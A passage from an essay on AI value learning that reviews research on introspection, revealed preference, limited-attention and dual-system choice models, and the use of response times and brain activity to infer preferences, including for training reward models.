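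Most of this evidence concerns the *causes* of people's choices. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows more than an observer about her own emotions, evaluations and plans. The shoppers were wrong about why they picked the stockings on the right, but nothing suggests they were wrong to think they cared about quality, not position. They closely resemble Armstrong's buyer, whose self-model also leaves out an influence on her choice. Armstrong's definition gives a sensible result for the shoppers because it treats the effect of position as a bias.

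But some mistakes about causes lead to mistakes about values. In an experiment on first impressions, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other, but his accent was essentially the same in both. Students who saw the cold version found his accent irritating because they disliked him, but they insisted that the accent had made them like him less. A system that relied on their self-models might find them a cold teacher with a different accent, when they would have been much happier with a warm one with the same accent.

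Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments in which people's reports about their own feelings didn't match their behaviour. In one, researchers showed pictures of snakes to people who feared snakes, played them a sound and told them it was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat stayed calm during the pictures. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but didn't say they were any less afraid.

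In another study, by Bem and McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinions. Their opinions moved towards what they had written, but they reported having held the new opinions all along. Unlike the philosopher, who knows that he has changed his mind about heroin, these students didn't notice that their self-models had changed, so a system that asked them whether their values were stable would have got the wrong answer. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, likewise include attitudes and self-esteem among the parts of the mind that may be inaccessible to consciousness.

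### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was among the most cited in research on consciousness, but no experimental programme had continued its work. A year earlier, they had found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons.

In that experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen.

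Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Even when the two faces looked quite different and people had as long as they liked to choose, they noticed no more than 27 per cent of the time. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed brings the overall figure to at most 26 per cent. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the later interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were afraid to say so.

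Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations that followed a swap as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some people gave a reason that fitted only the photograph they had been handed, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

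People's explanations were about the causes of their choices, and those that fitted only the wrong photograph were certainly false. The experiment also bears on values, because people accepted and defended an outcome they had just rejected. The woman holding the dark-haired photograph would presumably tell a system that asked her that she preferred that face, but a system that relied on her pointing would conclude that she preferred the blonde. Armstrong's definition seems to favour what she now believes about herself, even though the experimenter produced that belief by swapping the photographs. People might be harder to fool about things that matter more to them.

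A later experiment offers a possible defence of the definition. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they reached it through the wrong action, and that these mistaken rejections changed their later preferences. So what people believe they want may partly determine what they come to want, as we would expect if self-models are partly constitutive of values. But this also shows how easily others could influence values that depend on a self-model.

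### How well people know their own weights

The most favourable evidence for self-models comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They asked people to make 100 choices, either between imaginary rental homes or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

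Morris and colleagues assumed that people give each attribute a *weight*, and that a simple way to choose is to multiply each attribute by its weight and add up the results. Suppose somebody gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.8 and 0.2:

A = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.555

B = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.640

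She should choose B. From each person's 100 choices, a computer could infer the weights that best explained them. The analysis also allowed for shortcuts, such as choosing by a single attribute. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone fully weighed all the attributes, but only 40 per cent of these participants did. This may be one reason earlier researchers found people so inaccurate.

To see whether people were introspecting or just drawing conclusions from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to estimate the weights accurately. The people who had made the choices got no such bonus. These are the average correlations between the estimated weights and the ones the computer inferred:

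| What people chose between | Correlation for the choosers | Correlation for the observers |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | about 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | about 0.32 |

So the choosers passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set. A second experiment with homes gave a correlation of 0.86. Many people in the homes experiments had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average answer was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

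People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35 to 47 per cent correctly identified their whole method, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured explained the differences. Even people's ratings of their own insight didn't predict their accuracy. A value learner therefore couldn't identify the accurate self-models by asking people how well they know themselves.

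The setting probably helped, because the attributes were laid out in a table and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to notice when nobody lists them. The shoppers who compared stockings, for example, were not given a list of attributes that included position. It is also uncertain how far the results extend to biases. In a separate project, *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues remark that researchers often presume people are unaware of their biases but have rarely tested this directly.

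The weights in this experiment are supposed to represent how much people value each attribute, so knowing what caused a choice is almost the same as knowing what one values. But the computer inferred those weights from people's choices, so it would count a bias as a value. Suppose Armstrong's buyer took part in a version where one attribute was a random number. The computer would find that the number affected her choices, she would report that it hadn't, and her report would count as inaccurate. But that inaccuracy was Armstrong's first reason for calling the effect a bias.

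If she knew herself perfectly, she would report the number's true weight, so no error in her report would reveal the bias. A value learner would then have to know whether she thought the number *should* affect her. In Armstrong's second version, she showed this by blocking it. Morris and colleagues asked participants whether they thought one should use each shortcut, but didn't analyse the answers in their paper.

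## Two consumers who always choose alike

Like the computer in that experiment, economists usually rely on revealed preferences. If someone picks x when she could have had y, they conclude that she prefers x to y. But people often choose inconsistently, and economists disagree about whether such choices alone can show what is good for a person. The dispute closely resembles the one over algorithmic equivalence, with menus as the inputs and choices as the outputs.

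Aronowitz's diner is inconsistent in this way. She favoured the eggplant (y) until she noticed the Lanzhou noodles (z), and then she favoured the Xi'an noodles (x). Consumer A ranks the dishes x, y, z and considers every dish, except that she overlooks x when the menu has only x and y. Consumer B ranks them y, x, z and considers every dish, except that he overlooks y when the menu has all three.

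| Menu | A considers | A orders | B considers | B orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x, y, z | x | x, z | x |
| x, y | y | y | x, y | y |
| x, z | x, z | x | x, z | x |
| y, z | y, z | y | y, z | y |

In every row, each consumer orders the dish they rank highest among those they considered. On the full menu, A orders her favourite, and B orders x because he hasn't noticed the eggplant. Between x and y, A orders the only dish she has noticed, and B orders his favourite. They agree that x and y are better than z, so the last two rows are the same for both.

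A system that ordered for them from the menu of x and y should therefore choose noodles for A and eggplant for B. But if menus are the only inputs, A and B have the same policy, and an extensional method must give them the same ranking. A waiter could tell them apart by pointing out all three dishes before they ordered. A would still order x, but B would switch to y. An economist whose records show only menus and orders doesn't have that evidence.

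### What the choices still reveal

Standard revealed preference gives a contradiction here, because both consumers choose x when y is available and y when x is available. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, trace the problem to a hidden assumption that people consider everything on offer. In their model, a person has a complete and consistent ranking but picks the best of only the options she considers. Γ(S) denotes the options she considers from menu S.

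If Γ could be anything, choices would reveal nothing. We could always claim that she ignored everything except what she picked, and then any ranking would fit, much as any reward function fits any policy given a suitable planner. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add one condition:

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

In words, removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. They call a Γ that meets this condition an *attention filter*. It describes someone who looks only at the first page of search results, or who considers only the three cheapest suppliers. The condition can fail if she infers something from the menu, for instance if a long menu makes her suspect that the kitchen is bad at everything.

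Both A and B meet the condition. A overlooks x on the menu of x and y, and if the restaurant takes x off, she still sees only y. B overlooks y on the full menu, and if the restaurant takes y off, he still sees x and z.

Suppose we know only their orders. From the full menu they order x, but without z they order y. If they hadn't noticed z, removing it would have left them considering the same dishes and ordering the same one. So they must have noticed z and still ordered x, which means they rank x above z. In general, a person's choices reveal that she ranks one option above another if there is some menu from which she chooses the first, but would choose something else if the second were missing.

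Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, in their model, these inferences and whatever follows from them by transitivity are all we can learn about a consumer's ranking from her choices. (Transitivity means that someone who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z.) In our table, the only such inference is that x ranks above z. Three of the six possible rankings satisfy it, and all three fit the choices. The third belongs to a consumer C, who ranks the dishes x, z, y. She overlooks x when the menu has only x and y, overlooks z when it has only y and z, and places the same orders as A and B. So even though nobody ever orders the Lanzhou noodles, we can't conclude that the eggplant ranks above them.

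A further assumption about attention can identify the true ranking. If people always consider at least two options, they consider both dishes on any two-dish menu, so their orders from those menus give their true ranking, which is y, x, z. That is B's ranking, and the assumption excludes A and C because each sometimes considers only one dish. Lleras and colleagues proposed a different assumption in 2010, that a product which attracts attention on a crowded shelf also does so on an emptier one. This also excludes A and C, who notice x among three dishes but overlook it among two.

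But some evidence supports a story like A's. The pattern in the table is the *attraction effect*, in which adding an inferior option, or decoy, makes another option more popular. In experiments published in 1994, Lehmann and Pan found that new products can cause this effect by changing which products people consider. Masatlioglu and colleagues illustrate it with someone who, like A, considers her favourite only when the decoy is present. They acknowledge a rival explanation, that the decoy gives people a reason to choose the option that beats it.

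The orders in the table aren't evidence that the model of limited attention is true, because any pattern of choices from three options fits it. With four options, choices can contradict it. Suppose somebody picks x from {x, y, z} but z from {x, z}, and picks y from {x, y, t} but t from {y, t}. The model then implies that she ranks x above y and also y above x, which is impossible.

### The case for mindless economics

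Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the study of choice alone in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay economists had been discussing since about 2005. They were responding to *neuroeconomics*, which uses evidence from psychology and neuroscience to test economic theories. Economists commonly take inspiration from psychology, according to a passage reproduced on the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), but Gul and Pesendorfer objected to letting evidence about the brain decide between economic theories.

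*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) attributes three claims to the essay: that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, that a theory has no content beyond what it implies about choices, and that it should ideally represent people as maximising something. The second claim implies that two theories which predict the same choices are the same theory. If so, our descriptions of A and B are equivalent, at least in economics.

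This is a sensible view for many of the questions economists ask. A restaurant owner who wants to know how many portions of each dish to prepare can treat A and B as the same customer. If "utility" is only a summary of what people choose, finding that something else would make them happier doesn't refute the theory, because the theory isn't about happiness. Relying on choices also gives experts less freedom to overrule people. An expert who assumed that every customer was like A would bring B noodles even after B had read the whole menu and asked for eggplant.

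In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer replies that part of the essay defines economics to exclude evidence about the mind, and that nobody can debate a definition. He takes more seriously its argument that economists can explain odd behaviour in terms of ordinary preferences, beliefs and constraints. For example, they could describe A's oversight as saving the effort of reading the menu. Camerer agrees that such descriptions often work, but thinks that at some point borrowing the psychologists' concepts becomes easier.

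He also argues that evidence about the brain can help economists predict choices. About a dozen theories explain why people avoid bets with unknown odds, and neural evidence could help economists choose between them. In one study, Hsu and colleagues found that people with less activity in a region at the front of the brain avoided such bets less. They extrapolated this relationship to patients with damage there and predicted a value of 0.85 for the parameter measuring the patients' attitude to unknown odds. The value later estimated from the patients' choices was 0.82.

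That prediction is impressive, but it concerns choices that people had not yet made, and Gul and Pesendorfer could point out that the patients' choices confirmed it. Similarly, knowing what A and B notice would help us predict their orders if the waiter started reading the menu aloud. None of this shows that a difference inside two people's heads would still matter if they made the same choices in every situation.

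*How mindless is standard economics really?* objects more directly, arguing that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content cannot be revealed by any choice procedure.

### Welfare without a model of the mind

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted to judge people's welfare without first explaining their behaviour. Under their criterion, y is better for a person than x if she sometimes chooses y when x is available and never chooses x when y is available. If her choices conflict, the criterion does not rank the two options. The table compares its results for A and B with what we can infer from the model of limited attention.

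| Options | Bernheim and Rangel's criterion | Limited attention |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | No verdict | No verdict |
| x and z | x is better | x is better |
| y and z | y is better | No verdict |

The case for the criterion is that a person's choices deserve respect whether or not anyone can explain them. Bernheim and Rangel regard the preferences in economic models as tools for predicting choices. If someone's choices conflict, a ranking that an economist builds from them adds no information about which to follow. Some decision procedures also produce regular patterns of choice without any coherent goal. In that case there are no true preferences to find, and it is more honest to give no verdict than to invent one.

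Masatlioglu and colleagues reply that even this cautious criterion can be wrong. It would be wrong about C, who prefers the Lanzhou noodles to the eggplant. Their own example is a supermarket that sells four products. A customer ranks them t, x, z, y, but looks only in the first aisle, which holds two products. The supermarket always puts y and z there if it has them, never puts x in the same aisle as y, and uses t only to fill a space left by the others.

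Because x is never in the first aisle when y is on sale, the customer never chooses x when y is available. When only x and y are on sale, she buys y. The criterion therefore implies that y is better for her than x, although she ranks y last. The model of limited attention gets this right:

1. When all four products are on sale, the first aisle holds y and z, and she buys z.
2. When y sells out, x takes its place, and she buys x. Removing y changed her choice from z, so she ranks z above y.
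3. When z sells out too, t takes its place, and she buys t. Removing z changed her choice from x, so she ranks x above z, and therefore above y.

Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have likewise argued that judgements about welfare need a model of how people decide, but it is difficult to know which model to use. In their 2007 model, a person uses one criterion to eliminate options and another to pick from the shortlist that remains. This model can't produce the orders that A and B place. On a two-dish menu, A and B choose the eggplant over either of the other dishes, so neither dish can eliminate it. The Xi'an noodles must also be on the shortlist for the full menu, since A and B order them. The second criterion would then have to favour the noodles over the eggplant, but then A and B would also order the noodles when the menu has only those two dishes.

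Some other patterns of choice also fit both models, but the models can have different implications for welfare. Suppose somebody picks x from {x, y, z} and from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, and z from {x, z}. Under limited attention, we can infer only that she prefers x to y, so z might be her favourite or the option she likes least. If she uses a shortlist instead, y must have eliminated z from the full menu, and her second criterion must rank z above x. If we take the second criterion as her values, z is better for her than x. We could also count the first criterion as one of her values, but we can't tell from her choices whether it is.

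Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin looked for ways to identify mistakes by combining choices with modest assumptions about what people want. Suppose a fair coin has landed tails five times in a row, and a gambler would now rather have £10 if it lands heads than £11 if it lands tails. If all she wants from the bet is money, she must think heads is more likely than tails, which is wrong because the coin is fair. But her choice wouldn't be a mistake if she simply enjoyed winning on heads, so the argument depends on assuming that she doesn't.

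They also describe a case in which choices can't directly reveal what someone wants. A woman has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always divides it equally, because she would hate to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she is selfish, and strongly wishes that somebody else would make the decision and give her everything. Letting her hand the decision to someone who was sure to do that wouldn't reveal this wish, because she would be responsible again. We might still learn of it from how pleased she was when it came true, but that evidence would come from her feelings rather than her choices.

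In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) later gave a fuller account of when to trust people's choices, which he calls "selective deference to choice". He thinks we should disregard a choice only if the person misunderstood how her options were related to their outcomes. He also thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience into an overall judgement only when they need one, for example to make a choice or to answer a question about their well-being. He therefore doesn't assume that they already have true preferences for us to find.

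This approach could separate A from B. A's order from the menu of x and y is unreliable because she didn't know that x was available. If we ignore it, her order from the full menu suggests that x is better for her than y. For B, we would ignore the order from the full menu and conclude that y is better. But we would first have to find out what each of them noticed, and we can't learn that from their orders alone.

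Preference purification tries to recover the preferences that a person would act on if she made no mistakes, and it may also assume too much. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues that this approach depends on a psychologically and philosophically problematic model in which each person has a rational agent inside. We gave A and B fixed rankings, but a real diner's ranking of x and y might depend on what else is on the menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes gaps in a person's ranking that reflection or observation could fill in only one way from gaps that she could fill in several ways. If a diner's ranking has a gap of the second kind, learning what she noticed won't tell us which dish to order for her.

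### Are preferences more than patterns of choice?

Dietrich and List defend *mentalism*, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind and not just descriptions of behaviour. They think Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists have only pots, pans and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists accept that electrons exist, though they can detect them only by their traces, because their best theories require them. Dietrich and List argue that if the best explanation of people's choices requires preferences, we should accept that preferences exist for the same reason.

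They also reject the idea that choices must remain the only evidence, since scientists often find ways to observe what they once could only guess at. For A and B, this wouldn't take new technology, because we could ask them which dishes they had seen.

Mentalists don't have to treat every difference between two theories as real. Infinitely many utility functions fit a person's choices between gambles equally well, but they differ on whether she values one outcome twice as much as another. Dietrich and List note that most economists think there is no fact about which of these functions is right. They also agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that neuroscience can't replace economics. Dietrich and List place preferences at a psychological level of explanation, above the level of neurons, so they would have no reason to distinguish two people merely because their neurons work differently.

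Dietrich and List defend mentalism only for explaining behaviour, and set welfare aside. They report that Samir Okasha agrees with them about explanation but thinks a behavioural interpretation is appropriate when decision theory tells people how they ought to choose. A value learner acts on what it infers, so it does more than explain behaviour or tell people to choose consistently. Neither argument therefore settles which interpretation it should use.

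Johanna Thoma defends revealed preference with a limited concession to mentalism. She argues that economists may need to refer to a person's mental states to say which options she is choosing between, but can still define her preferences by her choices. This accounts for A, who never chose the eggplant *over* the Xi'an noodles, since she didn't know the noodles were an option. It would also preserve most of the revealed-preference method. But the concession is large for a value learner, which can't interpret A's choices without evidence about what she noticed.

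### The best option, chosen least often

People don't always choose the same thing from the same menu, so how often they choose each option can provide more information than a single choice. But the option they choose most often isn't necessarily the one they like best. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) describes someone who chooses her favourite of four options less often than any other option on every menu that an observer has seen.

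In their model, a slow, deliberate system makes the decision with probability α and always picks the best option. Otherwise a fast, intuitive system decides. It gives each option a fixed weight w, which might reflect how familiar or eye-catching the option is, and picks options in proportion to their weights. The probability of choosing x from the menu S is therefore

P(x, S) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (total weight of S) + α if x is the best option in S,

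and without the final α if x is not the best.

In their example, the person ranks four options x, y, z, t, and α = 1/5. The fast system gives x a weight of 0.1 and each of the others 0.3. When she chooses between x and y, the fast system picks x a quarter of the time, so the probability that she chooses x is ⅘ × ¼ + ⅕ = 40%. These are the probabilities for every menu that includes x:

| Menu | Chance of choosing x | Chance of choosing each other option |
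|---|---|---|
| x and one other | 40% | 60% |
| x and two others | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| All four | 28% | 24% |

An observer who saw only the menus of two and three options would probably conclude that she liked x least. Masatlioglu and Vu show how to get the right answer from the same data. When y is the only alternative, the odds of x against y are 2 to 3. Adding z raises them to 11 to 12. The fast system's weights for x and y stay the same, so it can't cause this change. The odds rise because the slow system still picks x a fifth of the time, while the fast system splits its choices among more options. Adding a rival therefore always improves the best option's odds against each existing alternative.

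Without x on the menu, the odds of y against z are 3 to 2, because the slow system picks y. When x is added, the slow system picks x instead, and the odds fall to 1 to 1. So she ranks x first, y second and z third. By making such comparisons for every group of three options, an observer can work out the only combination of whole ranking, α and weights that fits. The observer could then correctly predict that x would become the most popular option on the menu of four.

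Choices alone are enough here because the model makes strong assumptions. The slow system considers every option and never makes a mistake, the fast system's weights don't depend on the menu, and α is the same for every menu and lies strictly between 0 and 1. The observer must also know the exact choice probabilities for every menu of two or three options. Some of these assumptions are testable, since Masatlioglu and Vu give five conditions that the probabilities must satisfy if the model is right. They also report that the model fitted data from an experiment on choices over time better than several standard models did.

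No such test can show that the slow system's ranking represents what she values. Masatlioglu and Vu mention that the same formula could describe somebody who follows a recommended ranking with probability α and otherwise relies on her own weights. Suppose the ranking comes from a restaurant critic, and this person's weights reflect how much she enjoys each dish. She would choose every dish exactly as often as the person with two systems, and would order x for a fifth of her meals because the critic likes it best, but x would be the dish she enjoys least.

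## Response times, brain scans and cognitive models

Response times might distinguish the diner whose slow system picks her favourite dish from the diner who sometimes follows a critic, even though both order each dish with the same frequency. If the slow system is actually slow, the first diner takes longest over the meals it decides, while the second may need almost no time to follow a recommendation. A record of menus and orders leaves out the time between seeing the menu and ordering, and what happens in the diner's head during that time.

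### Why close calls take longer

People tend to choose faster when they like one option much more than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018), a working paper published in revised form in 2021, cites evidence of this from choices between colours, gambles, and payments at different dates. Even when people only have to say which of two numbers is larger, they tend to answer faster if the numbers are further apart.

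Psychologists often explain it with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person collects noisy evidence about two options until one is far enough ahead. Let r be how much more she values the first option than the second. After time τ, the evidence for the first option is

E(τ) = rτ + B(τ),

where B(τ) is random noise. She chooses the first option if E reaches a, and the second if it reaches −a. If r is large, the evidence soon reaches one of these limits. If r is close to zero, it wanders between them for longer.

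According to the formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025), when a = 1 she chooses the first option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)) and takes tanh(r)/r on average to decide. The table uses arbitrary units of time.

| Value of r | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (the options are equally good) | 1.00 |
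| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Doubling r from 2 to 4 hardly changes her choices. In 50 attempts, she would probably pick the better option 49 or 50 times either way. But her average response time almost halves, so an observer who times her can learn how strong her preference is even when her choices provide almost no further information about it.

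### A theorem about noisy choices

Response times can also help when choices are inconsistent. Economists usually assume that a person's utility varies randomly around a fixed average, and that the option she chooses more often has the higher average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which the second assumption is wrong.

Suppose a man repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed £1 and a 1-in-20 chance of £20, and his attitude to risk changes from day to day. On a given day, £m is worth m^α to him, so the gamble is worth 20^α/20 − 1 more than the pound. If α is equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 1.4, he gambles only when α is above 1, which happens 40 per cent of the time. But the gamble is worth 2.31 more than the pound on his boldest days and only 0.83 less on his most cautious ones. On average it is worth about 0.05 more, even though he usually takes the pound.

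Without assumptions about the random variation, then, choice frequencies reveal nothing about average utility. The theorem replaces those assumptions with one about time. It supposes that each time a person chooses between x and y,

- her momentary difference in utility, v, comes from a distribution whose average is u(x) − u(y);
- she chooses x if v is positive and y if it is negative;
- she chooses faster the further v is from zero.

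The distribution can be lopsided, as the gambler's is, provided it has no gaps. Let p be the probability that she chooses x. Let F_x(t) be the proportion of her choices of x that take no longer than t, and define F_y(t) in the same way. The theorem states that if

p × F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_y(t) for every time t,

then u(x) ≥ u(y) in every model of this kind that fits the data. In words, she values x at least as much as y if, whatever deadline we set, she is at least as likely to have chosen x by then as to have chosen y.

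Two hypothetical diners each choose between noodles and eggplant on 100 evenings. The table shows how many times they have ordered each dish by a given deadline.

| Deadline | First diner: noodles | First diner: eggplant | Second diner: noodles | Second diner: eggplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 30 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| 4 seconds | 50 | 25 | 35 | 38 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

An economist who saw only the orders would treat the diners alike. If noodles also lead at every deadline between those in the table, the theorem implies that the first diner prefers noodles. It doesn't establish which dish the second diner prefers, because he orders eggplant less often but quickly. For example, noodles might be better by 1 on 60 evenings and eggplant better by 3 on the other 40. His average difference would then be (60 × 1 − 40 × 3)/100 = −0.6, in favour of eggplant.

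The proof uses the fact that quick choices come from large differences. If x leads at every deadline, then for any size of difference, the person is at least as likely to favour x by at least that much as to favour y by at least that much. Her average difference therefore can't favour y.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that this rule, though cautious, always finds the right preference if the data come from a drift-diffusion model or from one of the standard economic models with symmetric variation. If we assume symmetry, response times can even reveal a person's preference between two options that nobody has seen her compare. Suppose she chooses z over x 75 per cent of the time and z over y 80 per cent of the time. For each pair, we take her response times when she chooses z and find the percentile given by (1 − p)/p, where p is the proportion of times she chooses z. This is the 33rd percentile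 for x and the 25th for y. If the times at those percentiles are 3 seconds for x and 2 seconds for y, the longer time for x means that she prefers z to x more narrowly than she prefers z to y, so she prefers x to y.

### What the clock does not show

The theorem doesn't assume a shape for the variation, but it does assume that a person prefers the option with the higher average utility. The gambler's average depends on how we compare his bold days with his cautious ones. We could divide all his utilities on a given day by 20^α, so that £20 is always worth 1. This wouldn't change any of his choices, but the gamble would now be worth about 0.05 *less* than the pound on average. We can use response times to choose a scale only if we assume that equally quick choices reflect equally strong preferences, whatever his mood.

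The theorem also assumes that people choose what they prefer at the time. Suppose we reverse all of a person's utilities and say that she always picks the worse option, and picks it faster the worse it is. This explanation fits her choices and response times just as well. It extends the anti-rational explanation from Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem to response times.

Even without such strange planners, response times may not distinguish a value from a bias. When Ruth and Paul refused the rude seller's chocolate at £1.80, both thought buying it would leave them 30p worse off, Ruth because of the unpleasant exchange and Paul because of his bad mood. Under the theorem's assumptions, they would have refused equally quickly.

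### Training reward models with response times

Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better, then train a *reward model* to predict the verdicts. The verdicts don't show how much better an answer is, and a clock could supply this cheaply. Sawarni and colleagues use a simple consequence of the drift-diffusion formulas. If Y is 1 when a person chooses the first option and −1 when she chooses the second, and T is the time she takes, then

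r = (average of Y)/(average of T).

In the row of the table where r = 2, the average of Y is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964, and dividing by 0.482 gives 2. For reward functions that are weighted sums of an option's features, they prove that error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards for a method based on choices alone, but only polynomially for their method. Their method also did better in experiments with synthetic and partly synthetic data, including one on preferences between images.

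*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds a method on the same ratio of average choice to average time, but lets that ratio depend on the options in ways other than the drift-diffusion formula. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a system that must adapt to a new type of person from examples in its input, without further training. It proves that the system can't adapt to every possible type from choices alone, but can if it also has response times. The proof assumes that people follow the drift-diffusion model and that several people of each type share exactly the same reward parameters.

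People differ in speed, and long answers take longer to read than short ones, so a slow verdict may have nothing to do with a weak preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar verdicts, such as those from one person. If that person takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 over another, the method trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two options in the first comparison than between the two in the second. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't need a formula linking seconds to strength of preference.

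In tests with artificial data, the method needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data to match a standard choice-only model. This advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so it came from the times. But the times came from computer models in which stronger preferences lead to faster choices. In their experiments with language models, they measured preference strength by how much annotators agreed with each other, instead of by response times. These results show that the method can use informative response times, but not that real annotators' times are informative enough.

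### Predicting choices from brain activity

A brain scanner can record a person's response to an option even when she isn't choosing. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) investigated whether such responses can reveal what she would choose. The team included both sides of an earlier disagreement. Bernheim and Rangel had proposed to judge welfare without explaining behaviour, and Camerer had defended the use of brain evidence in economics.

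In "Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices", Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel built statistical models that linked people's choices to their brain activity when they were not making decisions. They used the models to predict choices for new items and for new groups of people, and judged the predictions accurate enough to show that the approach could work. The predictions for new groups are especially relevant to value learning because they suggest that a system could learn the link from volunteers and then apply it to the brain activity of somebody whose choices it had never seen.

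Brain scans might help where choices can't reveal what someone wants. Kőszegi and Rabin's example was a woman who wanted all the money but not the responsibility for taking it. A scanner could record her response to the prospect of someone else choosing to give it to her. But a model trained on ordinary choices might misread that response, since none of those choices involved escaping responsibility.

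The models also reproduce any mistakes in the choices they learn from. If people in a bad mood undervalue chocolate and choose accordingly, a system that predicts their choices perfectly will undervalue it too. It would predict Paul's £1.50 offer correctly without detecting that he was wrong about the taste. To detect his error, it would have to identify which activity represents his forecast and which represents his enjoyment when he eats the bar. The same labelling problem arose with Alice at the card table.

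Other researchers have predicted choices from brain measurements, but errors in those measurements can severely limit both the predictions and what researchers can infer from the measurements. For example, if half the variation in a recorded signal is random error, a simple regression will estimate the link between the signal and a person's valuations at half its true strength.

### What counts as output?

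Response times are observable behaviour, but economists have traditionally left them out of the record of what people choose. Algorithmic equivalence, which requires A(x) = B(x) for every input x, has a similar gap because it doesn't specify what A(x) includes.

Quicksort and mergesort always return the same list, so they are equivalent if the list is the only output. But given 1,000 different numbers that are already in order, quicksort needs about half a million comparisons if it always splits the list around its first item, while mergesort needs about 5,000. If running time is also an output, the programs are no longer equivalent.

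The same applies to the two diners who order noodles on 60 evenings out of 100. A method that uses only their orders must treat them alike, but one that also uses their response times can treat them differently. The second method is still extensional, because it gives the same answer for any two people with the same orders and response times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that pupil dilation, blood pressure and brain activation may also carry information about preferences. If a brain scan counts as an output, even a method that reads a person's internal models from the scan is extensional.

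Armstrong claimed that only direct access to internal models breaks algorithmic equivalence. That is true if outputs are actions and words, but not if they include everything an instrument can detect. A defender of the principle therefore needs a reason to count some detectable signals as outputs and not others. Counting only what people do on purpose would exclude most hesitations, which are often good evidence that someone is unsure. If outputs are instead whatever other people can notice without instruments, the principle depends on how observant those people are.

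Recording more than a person's choices, such as their response times, doesn't always give a better account of their values. The poker program that checks whether 1 − P_win is below 0.5 performs one more subtraction than the program that checks whether P_win is above 0.5. A sufficiently accurate clock could distinguish them, but we still wouldn't know whether either Alice was trying to win. Response times can also fail to distinguish very different mechanisms, since Block's programmers could store a delay with every reply in their table so that the machine hesitated whenever Ruth would.

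Choosing between behaviour and internals is partly deciding where to measure. Someone who accepts response times but rejects brain scans needs to do more than say that only behaviour matters. They have to explain why a two-second pause before an answer counts as behaviour but the brain activity during it doesn't.

### Models of how people compare options

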